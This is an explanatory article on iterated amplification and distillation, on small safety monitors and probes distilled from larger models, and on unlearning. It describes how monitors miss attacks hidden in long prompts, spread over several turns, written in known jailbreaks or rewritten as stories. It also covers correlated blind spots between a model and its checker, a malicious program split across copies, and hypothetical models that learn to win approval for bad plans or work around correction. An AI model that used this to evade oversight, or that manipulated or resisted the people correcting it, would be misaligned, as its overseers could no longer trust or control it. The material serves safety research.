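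X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. Direct training used tens of millions of examples, while H answered at most 24,000 calls on any task. At $10 each, 24,000 calls would cost $240,000, and even 10 million correct answers would cost $100 million. The loop needed about twice as much computation per question, because each answer took 3 to 10 calls to both X and H′.

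However, H was a hand-written program, and the experimenters could write it only because they already knew how to split the problems. Christiano and colleagues say that the results do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them. They expect real tasks to need many more examples from H. Someone would also have to choose training questions that cover every subquestion likely to come up, as the experimenters did for the toy tasks.

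The experiments do show that training can remain stable when a model helps produce its own training data. This was not obvious beforehand, because a mistake by X could enter its training data and grow. To steady the process, the program answered subquestions with an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one.

OpenAI planned to use real people in later experiments. At the time of Cotra's summary, a non-profit called Ought was also gathering evidence on how well people can solve problems by delegating the parts.

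### How errors build up

In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the team it copied. The team was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than X was on the level below, because each of the team's answers depended on several replies being correct. These losses mattered little over the few levels the toy tasks required, but could matter much more over dozens of rounds.

Suppose each round keeps 99% of some property, such as the share of code changes on which the model applies the company's security rules. If the losses multiply, the share left after 50 rounds is

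0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. To keep 99% over all 50 rounds, each round could lose only about 0.02%. Ruling out a larger loss with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 tests per round without a failure.

This calculation may be too pessimistic because the same people take part in every round and can restore some of what the model has lost. If they restored a tenth of the missing share each time, the property would level off at about 92%. But they can restore only what they notice is missing, and noticing becomes harder as the questions become too difficult for a person to check.

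Errors also build up within a round. If an answer depends on ten replies, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is wrong. If the next round's answer depends on ten answers of that quality, that chance rises to 63%.

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, in which several copies answer the same subquestion and check each other. With three independent copies that each have an error rate ε, a majority vote between two possible answers is wrong with probability

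3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

A majority vote among three copies reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%, and a 1% error rate to 0.03%. If the copies start at 1%, an answer that depends on ten voted replies is wrong only about 0.3% of the time, so the error rate falls over the round. If they start at 10%, the ten replies include a mistake 25% of the time, and the error rate rises despite the voting. With ten replies and three voters, the error rate shrinks from round to round only if it starts below about 3.5%. These figures leave out any errors that distillation adds.

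Voting triples the number of calls for subquestions, but this increase doesn't compound from round to round because each new model answers alone. The harder practical problem is that votes are difficult to count for many kinds of answers. Two good reports on the same code change might have no sentence in common, so the copies would first have to agree on one report.

### Why copies fail together

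The fall from 10% to 2.8% depends on the three copies making their mistakes independently. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), a mathematical study of combining experts' opinions, calls independence the only truly restrictive assumption in the standard analysis. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they assign the same probabilities to answers when given the same input. If each copy always picks its most likely answer, all three votes are identical and voting corrects no mistakes.

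Sampling answers at random makes the copies differ, but this only helps with errors that occur by chance. Suppose a model is always wrong on 8% of inputs and makes random mistakes on another 2% of the total, so its overall error rate is 10%, as before. A vote among three copies removes nearly all the random mistakes but none of the others, so the error rate falls only to 8.1%. Adding more copies could not bring it below 8%. On an input where each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a vote among three raises the error rate to 65%.

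In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he has an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies would be much safer than one, because two of them would rarely have the urge on the same day. Nguyen describes a case where the group doesn't help. Kim almost never steals for fun but always does if a certain person asks, so all of Kim's copies would agree to steal if that person asked them all.

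A developer can check for shared errors by running two copies on questions with known answers. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of questions. In the example with 8% consistent errors, both would be wrong on just over 8%. Using models with different training would probably help more than adding copies. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for models that learn from themselves. Since the teacher and student often make the same errors, examples that disagree with the model may be more useful for training than examples that resemble what it already does.

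Christiano proposed security amplification for inputs that would make every copy fail. It limits how much each copy sees. Nguyen gives the example of asking a system with internet access why the Roman Empire was so successful. The copy in charge sees the question and some short answers from its helpers, but no web pages. The hope is that only long, complicated inputs can corrupt a copy, and that no copy sees one.

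The commenter eric_langlois argued that an attacker could still corrupt the system as a whole. The helpers pass instructions and results to each other, so together they can probably run any program. A malicious input could then contain a program split into pieces too small to look harmful. The researcher William Saunders added that copies with a narrow view would also find such an attack harder to notice.

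### What "preserving alignment" means

Stuart Armstrong objected to the scheme's central condition in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018). He argued that an AI system is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, may serve its user well as long as it can't influence which messages people send. Preserving that alignment would not ensure that the filter still served its user well if it gained such influence.

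To make the point precise, let T[n] be the tasks that the model from round n performs, and P[n] the courses of action open to it. It is plausible that one could ensure the following:

If A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n] using P[n].

But the scheme is meant to produce models that can do more, so A[n+1] must be aligned on the new tasks T[n+1] with the new options P[n+1]. The condition above doesn't cover those tasks or options.

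Splitting up a task can also leave a helper without the facts it needs to judge whether an action is acceptable. Armstrong imagines a helper that has to drive someone to an important meeting and must decide whether it may run over a pigeon. The answer could depend on whether the pigeon is one of millions or the last of its species. If every helper needs the full background, the system loses the benefit of splitting the task.

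Armstrong also worried that the loop could train models to manipulate people. Suppose a person asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good. The next model learns to produce plans that win approval quickly. After a few more rounds, the models may be very good at winning approval for bad plans, and the person relies on the same models to check those plans. A shared bias in how the models summarise information could be enough to cause this, even if they don't conspire.

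The main reply is that the loop only has to preserve corrigibility, not a complete set of human values. A corrigible model tries to be helpful and keeps its user in control. One commenter argued that slightly wrong values might give a model a reason to manipulate people or resist being switched off, while errors in corrigibility would probably have to be larger to have the same effect. The commenter admitted that this advantage might not be real. Nguyen describes the further hope that corrigibility reinforces itself, because a partly corrigible model would help people find and correct its faults. This would work like the example in which people restored a tenth of the missing share each round.

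Corrigibility is a clearer target than "alignment", and it allows a model to ask about the pigeon. But the gap between T[n] and T[n+1] remains, because a model that defers to people on small tasks may not do so on large ones. Armstrong was still doubtful, partly because people's preferences are inconsistent and a helpful model can change them by choosing what to tell its user. He was more open to a limited version, in which people run about ten rounds and use the result to work on the remaining alignment problems.

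### Christiano's own list of ways to fail

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best arguments that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, lists six obstacles that he thought might make it fail. The examples in the second column are invented.

| Obstacle | How it might appear in code review |
|---|---|
| Some thinking is too big to learn safely from a person and can't be split safely either | A reviewer senses that a design is wrong only after holding the whole program in mind |
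| Amplification turns out to need a much deeper understanding of how thinking works | Nobody can specify what the team would have to know to detect an uncooperative assistant |
| Amplification strengthens some errors or harmful aims | Reviewers and assistants trust tidy code, and trust it more with each round |
| Corrigibility is incoherent, hard to learn, fragile, or lost during amplification | An assistant accepts correction on single functions but works around it on whole systems |
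| No method can guarantee safe behaviour on the worst possible input | An assistant approves any change that contains a certain number |
| The overseer can't tell what the model is doing, even if amplification works well | The team sees a reasonable verdict but not the motive behind it |

Half of the money went to the researcher Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Langlois received $3,000 for his argument about security amplification, and Saunders received $2,000 for explaining a constraint on the design. Christiano said the criticism helped clarify his thinking, but he didn't abandon the approach.

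Another objection in the discussion was that creative insight can't be handed out as subquestions. A person may work on a problem for years before a solution suddenly comes to mind, and usually can't say which mental steps produced it. A model could still learn the skill by imitating the person's finished work, but one reply points out that this raises problems of its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related challenge in an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked Christiano to consider copies of a smart agent that knows little mathematics and runs for at most one day in total. If the copies can't accumulate years of learning, any deeper understanding has to come from how they work together. Nguyen reports that Yudkowsky worried that an arrangement powerful enough to produce such understanding could also produce a badly behaved system from well-behaved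 parts. Christiano answered that he aimed to build weak agents without harmful goals, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. This answer doesn't show that the aim can be achieved.

The disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is in general. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI thought proposals like his only obscured the core difficulties, while Christiano was not yet convinced there was a deep core difficulty. He said his optimism could change if AI systems became deceptive, depending on how they responded to simple oversight.

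### Expert iteration and the external score

Many of these worries would be smaller if something other than the person's judgement could show when a model had gone wrong. Expert iteration, a closely related method, has such a check. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without any human games, used this loop:

1. A neural network suggests promising moves.
2. A search program follows many possible continuations of these moves and uses the results to pick better ones.
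3. The network trains to predict the moves that the search picked.
4. The search runs again with the improved network.

The search is the amplification step, and training the network is the distillation step. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and the network also trains to predict the winner. If the loop introduces a flaw in play, the program loses games, and its developers can measure the decline. In iterated amplification, the standard for a good answer comes only from how the person splits questions and combines the replies. OpenAI says expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification has to build one from scratch.

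A commenter on Christiano's contest pointed out that the calculation that determines the winner in Go is well protected, because it never changes, uses the whole board, and doesn't depend on the player for information. In iterated amplification, a reviewer sees only part of the work and learns about the rest from copies of the model being trained. The commenter suggested removing these protections from AlphaZero, a related program, one at a time to see when training becomes unstable. For example, the player could choose which parts of the board the judge sees. This would test one of the main worries about iterated amplification in a setting where researchers could still count wins.

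### Self-distillation with extra information

In 2026 researchers have been testing a simpler kind of amplification on real mathematics and programming problems. They show a model the answer to a problem, then train the same model to do as well without seeing it. The teacher is no more capable than the student but has more information. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) traces this method back to "context distillation" in 2021, when researchers improved a model's behaviour with a prompt and then trained it to behave the same way without the prompt.

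*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined this method with on-policy distillation for competition mathematics. The student receives only the problem and writes a solution. The teacher is the same model, but it also receives a correct solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It then scores each token of the student's attempt.

For a problem x, a correct solution y\*, and a student's attempt ŷ, the loss averages this quantity over the tokens:

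D( p(· | x, y\*, ŷ₍<ₙ₎) ‖ p(· | x, ŷ₍<ₙ₎) )

Here ŷ₍<ₙ₎ is the part of the attempt before token n, and D measures how far apart the teacher's and student's probabilities are. In the egg problem, a model given "3 × 12 = 36" would probably assign a low probability to the plus sign in "3 + 12". The student therefore gets a correction at the point where it went wrong, without help from a larger model.

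The table shows average scores on four competition tests for models from the Qwen3 family.

| Parameters | Before training | Copying written solutions | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 28.8 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| 4 billion | 48.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| 8 billion | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.2 |

The gains are small, and the comparison favors all the trained models. Zhao and colleagues tested each one every 100 steps, up to 1,500, and reported its best score, while the original model had only one version to test. Self-distillation has a clearer advantage in efficiency. It used one attempt per problem, cut off at 1,024 tokens, while reinforcement learning used eight attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each. With the 4-billion-parameter model, self-distillation reached similar scores with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens.

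The smallest model gained the least and got slightly worse on one of the four tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it couldn't make good use of the solutions it was given. They also disclose that the student's prompts accidentally lacked the usual chat formatting, while the teacher's prompts included it, so the results apply to that combination of prompts.

The experiment also covered only one round of amplification and distillation. The teacher was always the original model, never the improved student, because keeping the teacher fixed made training more stable. The experiment therefore can't show whether errors would build up over many rounds.

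The information given to the teacher affects how well the student learns. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model learned facts from articles. The student reached 89% on a strict measure of accuracy when the teacher had both the article and a worked answer, and 75% when the teacher had only the article. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) tests four kinds of help for mathematics problems, from most to least detailed: a full solution, a strategy, a general direction, and the problem type alone.

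Giving the teacher too much help could teach the student the wrong lesson, because a teacher given the answer may be confident for reasons that the student can't infer from the question. *PSD* (2026) describes a variant called Purified OPSD that tries to remove the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from access to the solution, and to train the student on the reasoning that follows from the question. In another variant, SDPO, the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt instead of a correct solution.

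The code-review company could use self-distillation on changes whose flaws were discovered later. The teacher would see the code and the incident report, while the student would see only the code. If the report described a problem that nobody could have found from the code, such as an undocumented fault in another company's software, the student might learn to flag code without good reason.

For most difficult changes, the company would have no incident report or answer key. It could instead show the teacher the full record of an assisted review, including the subquestions, tests and reviewer's reasons. The student would then learn from a teacher that had read the hour of work behind the verdict, but it would also learn any mistakes in the review.

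## Small monitors distilled from large ones

A monitor for one known kind of harm rarely needs repeated amplification, and one round of distillation can be enough. Google and Anthropic have run small monitors on real traffic, although much of the monitors' training data came from experts or synthetic examples rather than a larger model's verdicts.

### From a policy to a working monitor

The developer of a monitor must first decide what policy it will enforce. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues, who distilled Llama Guard into students small enough for ordinary processors, began with a public list of 12 hazards. They merged hazards that had too few examples or looked alike, which left seven categories, such as physical harm, self-harm and sensitive information. These categories are hard to change later because they are built into the students, so a new rule requires new labels and more training.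 Llama Guard's policy is part of its prompt, and an operator can change a rule by editing the text.

The developer also has to check that the teacher can apply the policy. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) cites a study of regulatory compliance in which guard models and other monitors often detected broad signs of a violation but failed to apply the supplied rule to the situation. In the code-review example, the policy might forbid sending customer data to an outside server without approval. A teacher with this weakness might flag every change that mentions customer data, approved or not, and its student would learn to do the same.

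Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested several candidates before choosing a teacher. One candidate, a smaller Llama Guard with 1 billion parameters, rarely used the labels for self-harm and sensitive information, and a student can't learn a category that its teacher never uses. The researchers also removed any training prompt that appeared in the test set.

Harmful examples tend to be scarce even in a collection built to contain them. About 68% of the teacher's labels were "safe", and only about 1,300 of the 97,000 prompts were about self-harm. A model can get a low loss on such data by nearly always answering "safe". To prevent this, the training program multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by

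weight = √(examples without the label / examples with it), up to a limit of 12

For 1,300 examples out of 97,000, the weight is about 8.6. In a test with a very small student, removing the weights cut the share of harmful prompts the student blocked from 49% to 26%. None of the other choices tested made a clear difference.

The trained model outputs a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. They decided against tuning the threshold because their development examples were all harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored perfectly on them.

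Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tuned their monitors' thresholds on both harmful and harmless requests. The monitors are meant to detect requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. Suppose a low threshold gives 1% false alarms and 8% misses, and a higher one gives 0.5% and 12%. The weighted sums are 50 × 1 + 5 × 8 = 90 and 50 × 0.5 + 5 × 12 = 85, so the higher threshold is chosen even though it misses 50% more attacks. False alarms have the larger weight because attacks are rare in normal use.

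The last step is to test the monitor on traffic unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues trained on ordinary requests from one Google product and tested on requests from another. They also tested on very long prompts, which they had left out of training. These prompts mattered a great deal.

### Text classifiers on ordinary processors

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also trained students much smaller than the half-billion-parameter one. One of them, DistilBERT, has 66 million parameters and blocked 77.1% of harmful prompts, more than Llama Guard did. It took about 24 milliseconds per request on a desktop processor, a fifth of the larger student's time. But it wrongly flagged 10.3% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.8% for the larger student.

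As the students got smaller, they continued to get faster and raise more false alarms. A 22-million-parameter student took 8 milliseconds and had a false-alarm rate of 20.7%. A simple model that only counted words and letter sequences took 1 millisecond and had a rate of 25.2%, yet on the cleanest test set it scored slightly higher than any other student at naming the right category. In these experiments, the main benefit of a larger student was fewer false alarms. Many of the harmless prompts were designed to resemble violations, so false-alarm rates on everyday requests would probably be lower.

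The speed reported for the half-billion-parameter student is for a quantized version, which scored slightly lower than the full-precision model. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.467 across the seven categories, compared with 0.503 at full precision.

### Probes

A text classifier has to read each request from scratch. The monitored model has already read it, and its internal activations may already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. The simplest kind multiplies the activations x by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability:

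p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's input x is a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at a given layer, so the probe has only 4,097 parameters. It can judge a whole request by averaging its scores over all the tokens. Training changes only the probe, not the monitored model. If a large guard model supplies the labels, the probe is that model's student, though most of the probe's ability comes from the monitored model.

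A probe needs very little compute when it can reuse the monitored model's activations. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out that this is possible only if the model has already processed the text and the operator has kept the activations. Text from any other source requires a full pass through the model. A guard model that reads text needs no access to activations, so it also suits a company that rents a model and sees only its replies.

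In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language models as monitors for conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They trained the probes on activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using examples that GPT-4o had written and rated. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. The probe needed about a millionth of the computation. As few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used improved the probe noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed every prompted language model in the comparison.

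Kramár and colleagues compared many probe designs with Gemini models prompted to spot cyberattack requests. The table shows the error rates of the simplest probe, the probe they selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Error | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
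| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages over the whole prompt. If an attack takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes about 0.01% of the average. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the attack. However, a longer prompt is more likely to produce a spurious high score when the probe takes a maximum. Another probe that used a maximum missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 13.6%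 of ordinary long requests. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training cost 22 times as much.

The selected probe came close to matching Gemini 2.5 Flash for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and these findings guided the probes that Google put into Gemini. Small differences in the weighted error mean little because the uncertainty is large, and the larger gaps show that neither monitor is reliably better. Kramár and colleagues also cite a study in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher. This makes sense if the monitored model must decode a request before answering, since the probe can then read the decoded result, while a separate monitor may fail to decode the request.

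### Moving a probe to another model

A probe trained on one model is normally useless on another, because the numbers in their activations don't correspond. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each text by how it compares with a fixed set of other texts, called anchors:

1. Both models process the same 600 anchor prompts, and the program stores their activations from all layers.
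2. For each new text, the program computes the angle between its activations u and each anchor's activations v, which is arccos(u · v / (‖u‖‖v‖)).
3. A probe trains on these lists of 600 angles from the original model, with verdicts from Llama Guard 3 8B as labels.
4. The same probe then reads the lists of angles from the new model, without further training.

The method assumes that texts close together in one model are also close together in the other. Bakker and Louizos tested it on 1,000 prompts from each of two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The scores below are AUROCs, which give the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe reply above a random safe one (50% for guessing).

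| Probe and model | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe on its own model | 96.5% | 88.6% |
| Anchored probe on its own model | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| Moved between six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| Moved to OLMo-3-7B | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Moved to Gemma-3-12B | 63.0% | 72.6% |
| Moved to GPT-OSS-20B | 57.5% | 66.9% |

Probes transferred fairly well among the original six models, but on GPT-OSS-20B a transferred probe did little better than guessing on one collection. The BeaverTails figures for the last three models are very rough because only 1% to 5% of these models' replies were unsafe, or two to ten replies in a test set of 200. The losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos fixed the false-alarm rate at 10%, which is closer to how an operator would use a monitor. Llama Guard also supplied the test labels, so all these scores measure agreement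 with Llama Guard, and a probe that copied its mistakes would score higher for it.

### Why most alarms are false

Ranking unsafe texts above safe ones is not enough when harm is very rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
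|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of 10,089 alarms, only 90 are real, or about 0.9%. If π is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

At $10 per human judgement, checking every alarm would cost about $101,000, or $1,121 for each harmful request found. Catching all 100 harmful requests would hardly help, because the monitor would still raise 9,999 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 33,000 harmless test requests with no alarms. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had 600 harmless prompts, and a monitor that raised no alarms on those could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

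Half the examples in a test set are often harmful, as in McKenzie and colleagues' work, which makes a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be when harmful cases are rare. With a 43% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, about 98% of the best probe's alarms would be real on a balanced test set, but only about 0.4% would be real if 100 cases in a million were harmful.

An update to the monitored model can also change the false-alarm rate even if the threshold stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measured this for several updates. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-trained version changed the rate by at most a factor of two, but a doubling from 1% would add about 10,000 false alarms per million requests. The operator should therefore reset the threshold on fresh harmless traffic after each update, which requires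 no harmful examples.

### Two-stage monitoring

Most of those false alarms need not reach a person. A small monitor can check every request and pass its alarms to a large one. Suppose the small monitor costs 1% as much per request as the large one. Taking one check by the large monitor as the unit of cost, a million requests cost

1,000,000 × 0.01 + 10,089 = 20,089

This is about 2% of the million units needed to run the large monitor on every request. In general, the share is the ratio of the small monitor's units per request to the large monitor's, plus the fraction of requests the small monitor passes on.

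The large monitor never receives the ten harmful requests that the small one missed, so it cannot catch them, however accurate it is. The operator can reduce these misses by lowering the small monitor's threshold. If the small monitor then catches 99% of harmful requests with 10% false alarms, it misses one request instead of ten, and the total computation rises to 11%. A false alarm at this stage only uses some computation, so the small monitor can be far more sensitive than one that blocks requests itself.

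Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system at Anthropic, built to stop Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction. In one version, the small monitor cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the rule above, the total was about 43% of the cost of running the large monitor on everything. The small monitor accounted for 77% of that total, so the obvious next step was to make it cheaper. The team replaced it with a probe and also paired the large classifier with a probe, which cut the cost to an eighth.

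The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges per million, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. If 100 exchanges per million were harmful, at least 400 of those 500 flags would be false. People spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the system, and no attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

The two-stage version without probes also seemed to lose little protection. Testers found 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for a single large classifier (2 in 226,000). But with so few weaknesses found, the true rates could differ considerably, and the testers' questions and rewards changed between the two tests.

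Some systems send a larger monitor the cases the probe is uncertain about, rather than the ones it flags. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though again with wide uncertainty, and the combination could beat Flash at as little as about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the probe's median score and averaged the two monitors' scores. Selecting cases near the median suits a test set in which half the cases are high-stakes, but in ordinary traffic the median score belongs to a harmless request, so an operator would need to send the cases near the probe's decision threshold.

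The more careful check can also be another probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025), a simple probe gives a first score. If the score is uncertain, the program adds terms that multiply activations together, first in pairs and then in larger groups, until the score is clear. Trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 labelled examples, this method performed about as well as using all the terms on every request, and on average it used only slightly more compute than the simple probe.

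Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, built a similar system for diffusion language models, which write a whole reply at once and refine it over many steps. A simple probe scores every step, and the system counts how often the score falls close to the threshold. The simple probe was more likely to be wrong on requests with many close scores, so the system sends those to a larger probe. The two probes together have fewer than a million parameters.

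### Mistakes that pass from teacher to student

A student and its teacher may share a blind spot, in which case using one to check the other does little good. Some of what a student inherits is only a tendency in how the teacher labels prompts. Llama Guard almost never put a prompt in two categories, and the half-billion-parameter student never did so on the entire test set.

Other failures are harder to trace. Every model that da Cruz Filho and colleagues examined, from Llama Guard down to a student with 4 million parameters, caught only about 14% of harmful advice. They blamed the category, since models of all sizes failed at it. They may be right, because the definition overlaps with both innocent advice and ordinary crime. But every student had learned the category from Llama Guard's labels, so errors inherited from it would produce the same pattern. Training one student on human labels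 for harmful advice would help distinguish the two explanations.

Two models can also make the same mistakes when neither was distilled from the other. Suppose an AI agent and the model that checks it are each wrong about the safety of 10% of code changes. If their errors are independent, the checker catches nine out of ten of the agent's mistakes. If both are wrong on the same 8% of changes, it catches two out of ten.

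An accuracy score therefore can't reveal this weakness, but a comparison of errors can. Error consistency, an older measure, starts from the share of cases in which the two models are either both right or both wrong, and subtracts the share expected by chance:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases. The agent and checker with shared errors agree in 96%, so k is (0.96 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.78. It would be 0 if their errors were independent and 1 if they were identical.

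Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure for questions with several options. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' full probabilities. It replaces the observed share with the average over questions of

Σᵢ p₁(i) p₂(i)

where p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each sampled its answer.

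Goel and colleagues then had nine language models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B). Earlier work had found that language models favour their own outputs. In this study, every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, including models from other developers. After allowing for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score.

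Shared errors are enough to explain this, without anything like loyalty. A judge that has learned a wrong answer will mark it as right, and it will do so most often for models that have learned the same wrong answers.

Similarity also affects training. Across 12 pairs of models, a strong student gained more from a weak teacher's labels when the two initially made different mistakes. A teacher that makes the same mistakes as the student can correct fewer of them. The link between different mistakes and larger gains was much weaker, but still present, after Goel and colleagues controlled for the gap in accuracy between teacher and student.

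They also compared 130 models on two sets of exam questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If this continues, independent checkers will become harder to find just as people come to rely on them more. However, all the models date from before February 2025, and all the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions. The results are also only correlations. Showing that similarity causes the bias would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

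### Choosing monitors with different mistakes

Goel and colleagues mainly propose measuring the similarity between models, reporting it and correcting for it. An operator could run the monitored model and several candidate monitors on cases with known answers, then favour the candidate that is right most often where the monitored model is wrong. Picking a monitor from another company is not enough, because capable models from different companies made similar mistakes. A different internal design may not be enough either, since they found signs that the trend also held for Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture.

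Combining different kinds of monitor looks more promising. McKenzie and colleagues improved on their probe by averaging its scores with those of a language model that performed worse than the probe when used alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers picked up partly different signs of harm. Some checks, such as running tests on the code in the code-review example, don't depend on a model's judgement.

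The benefit of two monitors making different mistakes depends on how the operator combines their verdicts. Suppose 100 in a million requests are harmful, and each monitor catches 90% of them and falsely flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the second monitor checks only the requests the first one flags, and their errors are independent, the pair catches 81 harmful requests and raises about 100 false alarms. If the second is the first one's teacher and they make exactly the same mistakes, the pair catches 90 but raises 9,999 false alarms. If an alarm from either monitor is enough, independent monitors catch 99 and raise about 19,900 false alarms, while monitors that make the same mistakes still catch only 90.

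## Choosing which capabilities and traits are left behind

Besides monitoring for harmful requests as they arrive, developers can try to release a model that lacks the skills those requests call for. The most direct way is to keep the relevant material out of the training data, but Lee and colleagues consider it impractical to check and filter data precisely at the scale large models need. Developers therefore often train the whole model first, then try to remove the skills through unlearning. Distillation gives them another chance to leave those skills out, because they can choose which of the teacher's outputs the student learns from.

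### Why suppressed skills come back

Suppose a network has learned to multiply. Given "7 × 8", its middle layers compute 56, and its last layers turn this into a high probability for "56". Unlearning lowers the probability of correct products, and a small change in the last layers may be enough to do this. For instance, they might learn to spread the probability evenly whenever a multiplication sign appears, while the middle layers still compute 56. Retraining the network on a few multiplication problems then only has to reverse that change, which is much quicker than teaching multiplication from scratch. Real networks are less tidy, but the example shows how a skill can remain in the weights after it disappears from the outputs.

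A fresh student starts with random weights and learns only from the suppressed model's outputs. If the suppressed model spreads probability evenly over the same answers for "7 × 8" and "6 × 9", the student can match its outputs without working out either product. But if the suppressed model still gives "56" slightly more probability than "57" for "7 × 8", a student trained on soft targets can learn from the difference.

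Unlearning can also overshoot. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) read a model's answers from its internal layers after a common unlearning method had been applied. It reports that only about 20% of the answers in some later layers were right, on a test where guessing would be right half the time. A model that is wrong much more often than chance must still have information about which answer is right.

### A retrained original and a fresh student

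Lee and colleagues first tested what would happen if unlearning corrected a model's outputs perfectly. Their language model had trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Their 300-million-parameter arithmetic model had learned all four operations from equations and word problems mixed with English text. For each model, they also trained an oracle of the same design without the Korean, or without the multiplication and division. The oracle is the ideal result of unlearning because the unwanted skill is absent rather than suppressed.

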